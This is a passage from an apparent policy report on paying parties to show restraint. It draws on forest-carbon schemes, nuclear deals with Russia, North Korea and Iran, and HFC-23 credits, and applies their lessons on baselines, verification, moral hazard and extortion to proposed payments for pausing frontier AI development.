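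Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, estimated that the emissions avoided by Indonesia's restrictions were worth far more, at $5 a ton, than the payment Norway offered. They also found that the reductions would meet only 3 to 4% of Indonesia's climate pledge. They estimated that leakage was negligible, but another team concluded that it might have cancelled out the benefit.

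Norway got a bargain if Groom and colleagues are right, but Indonesia ended the deal out of frustration with the slow payment. Paying for results protects the payer from spending money on failure, but the recipient can't be sure whether the payer will accept the measurements or how long that will take.

### A randomized trial in Uganda

Statistical comparisons like the synthetic Guyana always leave some doubt about whether they are fair. Seema Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) avoided this in *Cash for Carbon* by assigning payments at random among 121 villages in western Uganda, where private owners were cutting their forest quickly. In 60 of the villages, owners could earn about $28 a hectare each year for two years if they did not clear their trees. Tree cover fell by 4.2% in these villages and by 9.1% in the others.

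About a third of the eligible owners joined. The payments did change behavior, because the two groups of villages would have lost about the same share of trees if only people with no plans to cut had signed up. The researchers found no sign that owners had cut trees elsewhere instead. Even assuming that owners would later catch up on their clearing, so that the payments only delayed emissions, the researchers estimated the benefit at 2.4 times the cost.

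Attaching conditions to the money seems to matter. In another randomized trial in Africa, unconditional payments did not reduce deforestation, according to *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The Ugandan trial is the strongest evidence that payment for restraint can work, but it involved poor landowners who gave up small amounts of income and controlled the trees themselves. Norway instead paid governments, which then had to restrain miners and ranchers.

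### Carbon projects that overstated the threat

A private project that sells carbon credits earns more if its baseline predicts more deforestation. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) compared such predictions with actual deforestation at 26 sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each site, they combined similar unprotected areas into a comparison area, much as Roopsind and colleagues did for a whole country.

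Only six of the 26 sites showed evidence of less deforestation than their comparison areas, and none of those six was in Africa. The Peruvian projects had predicted an average loss of 3,661 hectares a year without the projects, but appeared to save about 686. In Colombia the predicted loss was 2,550 hectares a year and the estimated saving was only 49, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The projects that had published enough data had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that about 5.5 million of these, or 6%, represented real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits.

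They suggest three reasons for the inflated baselines. Developers may have assumed that rapid deforestation would continue, when it later slowed. The rules usually fixed a baseline for ten years, so it did not reflect later changes. Some developers may also have deliberately exaggerated the threat of deforestation to sell more credits.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for West and colleagues' paper to be retracted or heavily revised. They had an interest in the outcome, since several worked for a forest-mapping company or a conservation group, and one sat on an advisory group at Verra, which had certified all the projects. But some of their objections were specific. West and colleagues had compared real reductions with the credits that projects expected, rather than the smaller number they later issued.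 Correcting this and another calculation error would raise West and colleagues' figure from 6% to 9.8%.

Mitchard and colleagues also argued that the satellite data miss some clearing and show some that never happened, which shrinks the apparent difference between a project and its comparison area. In wet forests the data detect 83% of real clearing and wrongly flag 0.2% of intact forest, so a project that saved 1,000 hectares would seem to have saved 828. Correcting for this raises the 9.8% only to about 12%. In dry African woodland the same project would seem to have saved just 110 hectares, which could make an effective project look useless.

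The choice of comparison areas was a more serious problem. Mitchard and colleagues point out that West and colleagues compared one Congolese rainforest project with four areas, three of which were mostly savanna. When they repeated the analysis without one of the filters used to select comparison areas, the result reversed at seven sites. The estimate for any single project is therefore unreliable.

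Later studies used larger samples and reached similar totals. The table compares three evaluations. Eos summarizes *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The last, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield and colleagues, 2025), combines six independent evaluations. *Nature Communications* published it in April 2026.

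| Evaluation | Sample | Share that reduced deforestation | Share of claimed reductions that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 26 sites, 6 countries | 23% | 6% (9.8% after Mitchard and colleagues' corrections) |
| Tang and colleagues | 66 sites, 12 countries | 32% | 13% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 projects | about 80% | about 9% |

The studies differ widely on how many projects helped. This may be partly because West and colleagues and Tang and colleagues counted only statistically significant reductions, and a single site is often too small for a modest effect to reach that threshold. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues pooled 40 projects and found that deforestation was 47% lower than in matched forest during the first five years, though the absolute reduction was small, from roughly 0.4% to 0.2% a year. So most projects probably saved some forest but claimed around ten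 times what they had achieved. Swinfield and colleagues found that the overstatement did not depend on which forest map they used, which largely answers the objection about satellite data.

They trace the problem to the developers' choice of comparison areas and models. Developers often compared their forests with ones more exposed to clearing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*. The market's value has fallen to about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion. Verra responded in November 2023 with a method under which it manages baseline-setting itself, as Third World Network notes. Swinfield and colleagues consider such changes necessary but insufficient, and want certifiers to check each project against a credible comparison afterward.

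### Paying for standing forest

A scheme that pays countries to reduce deforestation might pay nothing to those that have always protected their forests, as da Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues warned early on in *No Forest Left Behind* (2007). If payments were instead based on a predicted surge in clearing, these countries might collect large sums for doing nothing. Dezécache, Salles and Hérault identified this danger in Guyana and its neighbors in *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* (2018).

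Brazil proposed the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in 2023 and launched it at the climate summit it hosted in Belém in November 2025. It would pay governments about $4 a year for each hectare of tropical forest still standing, so the payments don't depend on a forecast. Satellites measure the forest, and countries that lose more than 0.5% a year get nothing. For each hectare cleared, a country loses the payment for 100 hectares, or for 200 if its annual loss is above 0.3%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil launches Tropical Forests Forever Facility to compensate countries for conservation*. At least 20% of the money must go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Governments must also show that the payments do not replace their existing forest budgets, according to the Brazilian research group Inesc (2025).

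Suppose a country has 50 million hectares of forest and clears 0.1% of it, or 50,000 hectares, in a year. The facility pays it $200 million minus $20 million for the clearing, or $180 million. If the country clears 0.4%, it gets only $40 million. If it would have cleared 0.2% without the facility, then the $180 million saved 50,000 hectares, at $3,600 per hectare, because most of the money went to forest that nobody was about to cut. The facility avoids arguments about how much a country would otherwise have cleared because it doesn't try to pay only for the additional forest saved.

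Project Drawdown's *What to know about the Tropical Forest Forever Facility from COP30* objects that $4 is far too little when cattle or soybeans can earn hundreds of dollars per hectare each year. But a government that allows the clearing also has $400 deducted, so it has a stronger incentive to prevent clearing than the $4 payment alone would provide. Farmers don't bear that deduction unless the government passes it on, and a one-time $400 is still small compared with many years of harvests.

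Under the original plan, governments and philanthropists would provide $25 billion and the facility would borrow another $100 billion. It would invest the total and pay forest countries from the returns left after paying its lenders. Rainforest Foundation Norway (2025) expected this to yield $3 billion to $4 billion a year. If returns fall, the forest countries' payments shrink first, so a country could protect its forest perfectly and still earn less because of events in bond markets.

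The facility's sponsors have been slow to provide money. At the climate summit in November 2026, Brazil's environment minister said they had mobilized $7.8 billion, short of the year's $10 billion target. The first stage now aims for $50 billion instead of $125 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026). At the same rate of return, $50 billion would produce $1.2 to $1.6 billion a year, enough to pay $4 per hectare for 300 to 400 million hectares. Canada then promised up to C$560 million over four years, according to EconoTimes' *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility* (2026).

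Some of the largest pledges depend on other countries' contributions. Norway's loan of up to $3 billion requires the facility to reach $10 billion by the end of 2026. If the $7.8 billion total includes that loan, as it appears to, missing the target could cut it to less than $5 billion. Indonesia will invest $1 billion once Brazil moves ahead with its contribution. These conditions discourage free riding, but a shortfall from a few sponsors can delay everyone's money.

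### Buying AI restraint against a forecast

Payments for AI restraint would also depend on a forecast, and the seller would know more about it than the buyer. Suppose a developer says that it will finish a dangerous model in March, and a payer buys a delay until September. If the developer would really have finished in August, the payer has paid for six months of delay and received one. The forecast also affects the price of each month. The hypothetical company with $50 billion in annualized revenue would lose about $20 billion in its first year from a 90-day pause if its sales were going to triple, but only about $10 billion if they were going to double, so it would have an incentive to predict that they would triple.

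Forest projects overstated their results tenfold even though satellites recorded the clearing and certifiers approved the baselines. Deliberate fraud need not explain much of this. Developers had several defensible ways to calculate a baseline, and the more alarming ones paid better. An AI company would have a similar choice among growth curves, so the payer should have someone else make the forecast, by a method that both sides accept before they discuss money. (How well anyone can forecast AI progress is a question about verification.)

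An AI payer would also find it harder to learn afterward whether its money had made a difference, and might never find out. Researchers could compare forest projects with thousands of unprotected areas, and Guyana with countries that had no deal. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each reacts to what the others do, so a developer that was not paid is a poor guide to what a rival that was paid to pause would have done without the money.

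A payer could avoid this by copying the Tropical Forest Forever Facility and paying for a measurable condition instead of a reduction. The payer could offer a fixed monthly sum to any frontier developer that keeps its training runs below a limit and admits outside evaluators, with steep deductions for violations. Some of the money would still go to developers that would have stayed below the limit anyway. But the waste could be smaller than with forests, because the payer could make the offer only to the few developers near the frontier, while the facility pays for huge areas of remote forest.

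The payer should also assume that the restraint is temporary. A developer can resume training as soon as the payments stop, and Brazil's experience suggests that a new government may abandon the arrangement even while money is still available. Temporary restraint can still be worth buying. Jayachandran and colleagues found that the payments in Uganda were worth their cost even when counting only the value of delay. For AI, a similar calculation would depend on how much safety research gets done during the delay.

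Norway's practice of paying only after verifying results would be hard to copy in an AI agreement. Indonesia lost little security while it waited for its $56 million, but a state that held back its AI program could not safely wait as long. It would probably insist on regular installments and a deadline for the payer to accept or dispute each measurement, so that a disagreement over one month's figures could not delay payment for years.

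## Payments between rivals for giving up nuclear capabilities

Two governments racing to build advanced AI would be more like nuclear rivals than like Norway and Guyana, or the donors and recipients of the ozone fund. Each would suspect the other of cheating and worry that whatever it gave up might decide a war. The United States has tried to buy restraint from nuclear rivals in three well-known deals. Only the purchase of uranium from Russian weapons ran to completion. In the other two, the United States promised fuel oil and reactors to North Korea and joined five other powers in lifting sanctions on Iran.

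### Weapons uranium for American power plants

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most power plants need uranium with 4 to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. The Soviet Union made more than 1,000 tons of weapons-grade uranium, and after it collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared thieves or unpaid scientists would sell some of it. In February 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tons over 20 years and sell the result to the United States as reactor fuel. In a retrospective on the program, Pavlov and Rybachekov equate the 500 tons with 20,000 warheads.

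The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), then owned by the US government, paid Russia and resold the fuel to electric utilities. The opening price was $82.10 per unit of enrichment work, according to *Energy from Bombs*, a State Department adviser's account (Timbie (2004)). The 500 tons held 92 million such units, worth about $7.5 billion at that price, plus the value of the natural uranium in the fuel. In 1999 the US Congress's auditors expected Russia to receive about $12 billion in all (GAO (1999)), or roughly $600,000 per warhead. Utilities needed fuel anyway, so taxpayers bore only a small part of the cost.

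Russia's gains included access to the US uranium market, which had been closed to it. In 1992 US trade officials demanded a deposit of 116% of the value of any Russian uranium, which effectively kept it out. They then exempted uranium from dismantled weapons. The exemption gave Russia a reason to pass off newly enriched uranium as diluted weapons material, and buying that would not have made the United States any safer.

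Each year Russia mixed 30 tons of uranium enriched to 90% with 885 tons enriched to 1.5%. Those inputs contain about 40 tons of uranium-235, so the 915 tons of product should be 4.4% uranium-235. To check this, American instruments on the outside of three pipes measured the two inputs and the product, according to the Arms Control Association. American inspectors also visited four Russian plants. Russia had matching rights at USEC and five American fuel makers to confirm that the fuel did not end up in weapons.

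### Why the deliveries continued

Payment problems caused by trade restrictions interrupted the deliveries. USEC paid promptly for the enrichment work, but the restrictions kept Russia from selling the natural uranium, which made up a third of the fuel's value, in the United States. From 1995 the uranium piled up and Russia was not paid for it. Russia held back some shipments, and by the end of 1998 it was 9 tons behind. Two attempts to have Western companies buy the uranium failed. In March 1999 the US government bought two years' worth for $325 million and promised to keep it off the market for a decade. Three Western companies got options on most of the rest, and Russia could take back whatever they declined.

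Russia stopped shipping again in May 2000 because a Swiss company with an old claim against it was trying to seize the payments in American courts. President Clinton blocked any dealings in the payments that the Treasury had not licensed, and deliveries soon resumed. USEC, by then a private company, had asked the government for compensation because market prices had fallen below what it paid Russia. Officials responded by interviewing possible replacements for USEC, which then dropped the request.

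The last shipment of Russian uranium fuel reached Baltimore in December 2013 (The Moscow Times, *Final Uranium Fuel From Russia Arrives in U.S*, 2013), less than three months before Russian troops moved into Crimea.

The deal survived these disputes partly because neither side had to trust the other for long. Russia delivered uranium that both sides could weigh, and USEC paid for the enrichment as the fuel arrived, so if one side had defaulted, the other would have lost little more than one shipment. Once diluted, the uranium could not be used in bombs unless someone enriched it again.

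Both sides also had their own reasons to finish the program. According to The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal*, it brought cash and jobs to Russia's nuclear industry when the industry badly needed them. The United States came to depend on the fuel for nearly 10% of its electricity, which gave it a strong motive to fix each problem, even though the program hurt American uranium miners and workers at an Ohio enrichment plant that closed.

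However, Russia gave up nothing it still wanted for defense. It had decided in 1992 that the 500 tons exceeded its military needs, and it kept at least another 500 tons. The purchase is good evidence that a payer can buy a rival's surplus, but weak evidence that it can buy a capability the rival wants to keep.

The same contract helped disarm Ukraine, which had inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads and wanted compensation for the uranium in them. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to send Ukraine reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance with later deliveries. Timbie calls this compensation crucial to Ukraine's decision, along with security assurances. Ukraine could use the fuel once it arrived, but the assurances had to hold for decades. After Ukraine had given up its warheads and could no longer withhold them, Russia, which had also given assurances, seized Crimea in 2014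 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022.

### North Korea's frozen reactors

In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor that made plutonium, a bomb material, and was building two larger ones. Under the *Agreed Framework*, signed that October, it froze all three, along with the plant that extracted plutonium from spent fuel. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, stayed to monitor the freeze.

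In return, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material. Until the first reactor was running, the consortium would supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the lost energy. The United States also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, lower trade barriers and, in stages, full diplomatic relations, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. The Heritage Foundation, an early critic, estimated in *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement* that the reactors would cost about $4.5 billion and expected South Korea to pay about half.

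Each side held back its biggest concession. According to Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, North Korea would dismantle the frozen plants only when the new reactors were nearly finished. It would not receive the main nuclear components until it had satisfied the IAEA about its past activities. This order protected both sides against a sudden default, but it meant that most of the bargain lay years ahead.

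The freeze held for eight years. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium. The consortium suspended oil shipments the next month, and in December North Korea announced that it would restart its plants, then expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it said it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* says that the first reactor, due in 2003, was unlikely to run before 2008. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

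### Who broke the Agreed Framework

In one account, North Korea cheated. It denied having made the 2002 admission, but the Arms Control Association reports that when American officials later showed it new evidence, it conceded that the program existed. They dated the program to the mid- or late 1990s, while the oil was still arriving. Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department until 2000, said Washington had known of the cheating since 1998. The Clinton administration presumably thought the plutonium freeze was worth keeping anyway.

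Scoop's *The 1994 Agreed Framework*, an opinion piece, instead blames the payer, arguing that North Korea met its obligations to the letter and that the United States deliberately did not. The reactors were years late, and the two countries never exchanged ambassadors. Even *A Bridge Too Far* (2008), which credits the consortium with impressive progress, describes its start as slow and uncertain. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the deal and were reluctant to pay for the oil.

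The dispute is partly about what North Korea had agreed to give up. The freeze covered named plutonium plants and did not mention enrichment, but North Korea had also agreed to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. On that reading, the secret enrichment program broke the agreement, and the claim that North Korea complied "to the letter" is wrong. The delay in supplying the reactors may still have mattered, since a government that doubts it will be paid has a reason to prepare an alternative. The evidence does not show which side's failure came first.

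North Korea's hidden program was also a form of leakage within its borders. The United States had paid to close one route to a bomb, and North Korea shifted work to another that inspectors were not watching. The United States responded by stopping its oil shipments, which punished North Korea for the program but also ended a plutonium freeze that inspectors could confirm was working. Within months, North Korea had access to enough spent fuel for several bombs. A payer who discovers partial cheating may do better to reduce the payment than to end it.

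### Sanctions relief for Iran

The 2015 agreement with Iran had much tighter terms. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67% for 15 years and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It shipped about 11 tons of its stock to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The IAEA could monitor Iran's known plants continuously and demand access to suspect sites, with a time limit for settling disputes over access. In January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed these steps, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their nuclear sanctions.

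Sanctions relief costs the payer little cash. Much of the benefit to Iran was access to its own money. It had about $100 billion of reserves frozen abroad, and the US Treasury expected it to be able to use around $50 billion of that. The rest of the benefit came from selling more oil. The payer can also reverse the relief almost immediately, whereas Iran could not quickly recover 11 tons of uranium or remove the concrete from a reactor core.

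The value of the sanctions relief also depended on whether private companies would do business with Iran. If an oil company needs eight years to recover an investment there and sees a 15% chance each year that sanctions will return, the chance that they stay off long enough is only 27%. Many companies stayed away, so Iran gained less than the terms implied even while Washington complied. Airbus agreed to sell Iran about 100 aircraft and had delivered three when the deal collapsed.

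President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits, apart from two small overruns on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Critics objected that the main limits expired after 10 to 15 years and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles. Israel had also just published documents about past weapons work that Iran had denied. None of these complaints showed a breach of the enrichment limits, so the United States, as the payer, broke the deal first. Iran kept to the terms for another year, then exceeded them in steps, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

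In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that this stock is still unaccounted for and that Iran has not let anyone inspect the bombed plants since. The IAEA does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

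### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. In June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the fighting and settle the nuclear question within 60 days. The United States would immediately allow Iran to sell oil, and a final deal would lift all sanctions. *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026) also describes a promised $300 billion reconstruction fund with no clear source of money. At a minimum, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on its own soil under IAEA supervision, much as Russia had.

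The deal broke down within a month over a separate issue, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had promised its "best efforts" to secure safe passage through the strait, a vital route for oil tankers. Iran took this to mean it could manage the traffic, while the United States thought the strait should be open to all. Iran attacked ships that used a route outside its control. The United States bombed Iran, revoked the oil waivers and restored its naval blockade. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reports that each side accused the other of violating the agreement first. The two sides had no way to measure "best efforts", whereas the uranium purchase had an expected figure for every pipe.

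The 60 days ran out on August 17 without a final deal. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled over uranium by late November. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its uranium stock and never resume enrichment. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, was willing to discuss the 60% uranium but would not send it abroad, and asked what an agreement was worth if the other side broke it two months later.

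Iran sent uranium abroad in 2015, so its refusal to do so now is probably partly a response to the US default in 2018. The uranium stock is the main thing Iran can still withhold if the United States defaults again. On December 5 Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In an interview reported a day later, he said the United States must first meet Iran's seven demands or take steps to build confidence, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

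### Uranium, chips and trained models

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many ordinary uses, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. Several proposals therefore treat advanced chips as the counterpart of weapons uranium, because chips are physical, scarce and countable.

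A payer could copy the uranium purchase by buying a rival's chips. At about $31,000 each, 100,000 top chips would cost around $3.1 billion. Inspectors could count them, and the payer could pay on delivery. But Russia was selling from a fixed stock, because the Soviet Union had stopped making uranium for weapons in the late 1980s. A chip seller could spend the $3.1 billion on newer chips, so the purchase would achieve little without a cap on the seller's total chips. Russia could also check that its uranium went into power plants. China would want similar proof that the chips it sold were not training American models.

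Countries could instead keep their chips and accept inspections. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would give members 120 days to list their large chip clusters and move them to declared sites, which inspectors should be able to reach from an international airport within about 12 hours. This resembles the IAEA's monitoring in Iran more than the Russian purchase, and it would share the weakness exposed in Iran, where inspectors lose track of the material once the host shuts them out.

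Trained models are much harder to sell than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a single one-terabyte drive. The owner can hand over a copy or delete one in front of witnesses and still have another, so the payer cannot remove the model as the United States removed uranium. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A payer therefore has to buy restraint before the dangerous model exists, while the seller still needs a large cluster to make it. (How to measure that restraint is a question for verification.)

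Knowledge survived the nuclear deals too. North Korea restarted its reactor within months of expelling the inspectors. Hatz cites Toby Ord's argument, based on Soviet spying on the first atomic bomb project, that key ideas about AI would leak even under wartime secrecy. Knowledge did less damage to the nuclear deals because a country that knows how to build a bomb still needs the material, and the amount it needs hardly changes. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If it fell by two thirds a year, a chip limit that kept a developer at a tenth of the computing power it needed would no longer hold it back after little more than two years, so a payer would have to keep lowering the limit.

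The motives also differ. Russia in 1993 was short of cash and had uranium to spare, while neither the United States nor China has spare AI capability that it would be glad to sell. A rival that is behind may also see any freeze as a way to keep it behind. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and Hatz describes research that attributes the rejection to a suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent.

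Looser export controls on chips would be the nearest equivalent to sanctions relief. The United States could restore the controls as quickly as it restored sanctions on Iran, so China would presumably prefer large early deliveries to a promise of future licenses. The United States would want the opposite, because delivered chips could train the systems China had agreed not to build.

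## Moral hazard and extortion

Any payment for restraint can create *moral hazard*, meaning that it gives people a reason to do more of what they are paid to stop. If a payer offered AI developers $20,000 for each advanced chip they left idle for a year, a developer with 50,000 chips would collect $1 billion. That would cover almost two thirds of the cost of another 50,000 chips at about $31,000 each. If the developer bought them, it would have twice as many chips when the pause ended.

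*Extortion* means threatening a harmful act that one would not otherwise choose, in order to be paid not to do it. Suppose a state has no serious AI program because one would cost $40 billion and earn only $10 billion. It announces a program anyway and tells worried governments that it would cancel the program for $15 billion.

A payer can tell moral hazard from extortion by asking what the recipient would do if nobody ever paid. The developer would still run 50,000 chips, while the state would build nothing. The developer's extra chips remain dangerous if the payments stop. Paying the state its $15 billion costs the payer money but doesn't make the world more dangerous, at least until other governments notice and announce programs of their own.

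### Paying polluters can attract more of them

Baumol and Oates, in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1975), compared a tax on pollution with a payment for reducing it. A factory already in business makes the same cuts under either one, because at a rate of $10 a ton, each extra ton costs the owner $10 in tax or lost payment. But the tax lowers the factory's profits and the payment raises them, so in the long run the tax drives some factories out of the industry, while the payment draws new ones in and keeps failing ones open.

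Baumol and Oates showed that paying factories to pollute less can increase total pollution in a competitive industry where pollution rises with output, because the extra profit attracts new factories. Suppose 100 factories emit 100 tons each, or 10,000 tons in all. If a payment persuades each of them to cut its emissions to 80 tons but attracts 30 more factories that also emit 80 tons each, the total rises to 10,400 tons.

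Few companies could afford to enter frontier AI just to collect a payment. The bigger problem may be that payments keep weak developers open. A developer that is running out of money might normally sell its chips or merge with a rival. But if it expects billions for accepting safety limits, its investors have a reason to keep funding it.

### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

The best-documented case of moral hazard in a scheme like this comes from the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The mechanism let rich countries meet some of their obligations by buying carbon credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries.

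Nineteen of these projects were at chemical plants that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of Teflon. Making HCFC-22 produces a small amount of HFC-23, a waste gas that plants in developing countries had been releasing into the air. The scheme counted one ton of HFC-23 as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide, so destroying a ton earned 11,700 credits. A plant could burn the gas for less than €1 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. The plants eventually received more than 540 million credits, about a third of all credits issued.

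*Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (Wara, 2007) drew attention to the problem, and a longer article, *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (2008), gave the figures. A kilogram of refrigerant sold for about €1.60. Making it produced about 30 grams of HFC-23, which counted as 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, destroying that waste earned the plant €3.51 and cost it €0.09. The plant earned more than twice as much from its waste as from its product, so it had a reason to make refrigerant even if nobody wanted it.

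The buyers also paid far too much. Destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost about $31 million a year, but Wara expected the buyers to pay between €250 million and €750 million for a year's worth.

The scheme's executive board had foreseen the danger and set limits. Only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could take part, and they could not earn credits for output above their past peak. The board also capped the HFC-23 that could earn credits at 3% of a plant's refrigerant output, even if the plant produced more.

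Each limit left room for manipulation. The board announced the scheme in 2003 but counted production through 2004, so managers had time to raise their peak output. Output at the participating plants grew by 50% between 2002 and 2004, compared with a forecast of 33% for the industry. Wara could not tell from public data whether the managers were responding to demand or to the credits. The plants' waste rate averaged 2.99%, almost exactly the maximum, though one DuPont plant in the United States had cut its rate to 1.3%. Without credits, a manager would want a low rate, because waste uses up energy and materials.

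Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it. Total refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. The CDM Meth Panel, which advised the CDM's board, reported in 2010 that twelve plants stopped making refrigerant when they reached their limit for credits. Six produced more than the limit and two produced less. The board suspended the rules for HFC-23 projects that year, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a campaign group that had asked for the change. The European Union and New Zealand then stopped their companies from using the credits.

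Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for industrialized countries, had weaker oversight. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found waste gas production rose dramatically at two Russian companies' plants after crediting began in 2008. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three Russian projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and raised production to unprecedented levels. Kollmuss told reporters that the researchers could not prove fraud, and a Russian expert rejected the accusation (The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*). But demand for refrigerant does not easily explain the timing.

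### Whether the credits did more harm than good

The scheme may not have been harmful overall, although it did create perverse incentives. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) compared twelve projects in China and Mexico with estimates of what the plants would have emitted without the scheme. Each plant's limit stayed fixed for years while the refrigerant market grew, and plants that outgrew their limits still burned the extra waste without receiving credits for it.

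In the middle estimate, the plants received credits for about 5,900 tons of HFC-23 that they would never have released, and destroyed about the same amount without credit, so the credits almost exactly matched the real cuts. But this result depends heavily on how fast the plants would have grown. With slow growth, the credits exceeded the real cuts by almost 8,000 tons, and with fast growth they fell short by 34,000 tons. Even in the middle case, the buyers paid many times what the reductions cost.

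The payments also discouraged the Chinese government from requiring plants to destroy HFC-23. A plant could earn credits only for cuts it would not otherwise have made, so such a law would have ended the credits. China instead taxed the plants' credit revenue at 65%, and the fund it built from this tax had passed $2 billion when Wara was writing. In India, plants could release the gas freely from the end of their crediting in 2013 until October 2016, when the government ordered them to destroy it.

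Much of the restraint ended with the payments. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated global emissions from measurements of the air. Emissions fell from 13,300 tons in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, while the scheme was expanding, then rose to 14,500 in 2014, after the credits had ended. Stanley and colleagues attribute the rise to new plants that didn't burn their waste and some old plants that stopped doing so. China and India then reported enough cuts to bring the global total down to about 2,400 tons by 2017, but measured emissions reached 15,900 tons in 2018, a record at the time. Emissions had fallen to about 14,000 tons by 2023, still about five times what countries had reported for 2021, according to Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under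 the Kigali Amendment*.

### Why the payer cannot simply refuse

Calel (2011) argues in *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment* that better baselines would not have solved the problem. Even a board that knew exactly what each plant would have done without payment might have paid, because the plant was already running when the board decided.

In a hypothetical example, an AI company can build an ordinary product that earns $5 billion or a risky one that earns $3 billion. Without any payment, it builds the ordinary one. Once under way, the risky project would impose an expected loss of $20 billion on the payer. Making it safe would cost the company $2 billion, which it won't spend unless it is paid to. The payer would offer $6 billion to have the project made safe, so the company starts it and ends up with $7 billion ($3 billion in earnings, minus $2 billion for safety, plus the $6 billion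 payment). The payer has spent $6 billion to remove a danger that exists only because the company expected the money.

The company has no reason to believe a payer that announces beforehand that it will never pay for such projects, because once the company started one, refusing would cost the payer $20 billion and paying would cost it $6 billion. Calel finds that repeating the game does not help, because the developer does best by starting the project every time. A payer might refuse once and accept the damage, hoping to gain a reputation for toughness. In the carbon scheme, that would have meant some extra emissions, but a payer that fears an AI catastrophe cannot risk one to build a reputation.

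The argument applies when the company can prevent the harm cheaply and most of the harm falls on others. Most of the harm from AI would fall on others, but preventing it is often expensive, since a long delay could cost a developer tens of billions of dollars. The trick is therefore more tempting with cheap restraints, such as an extra round of testing.

### Extortion and the Coase theorem

If a factory has the legal right to pollute, its owner can threaten to pollute more. Mumey (1971) raised this objection to Coase in *The "Coase Theorem": A Reexamination*, and Daly and Giertz (1975) took up the same problem in *Externalities, Extortion, and Efficiency*. Somebody could light a smoky fire next to a laundry just to collect money for putting it out.

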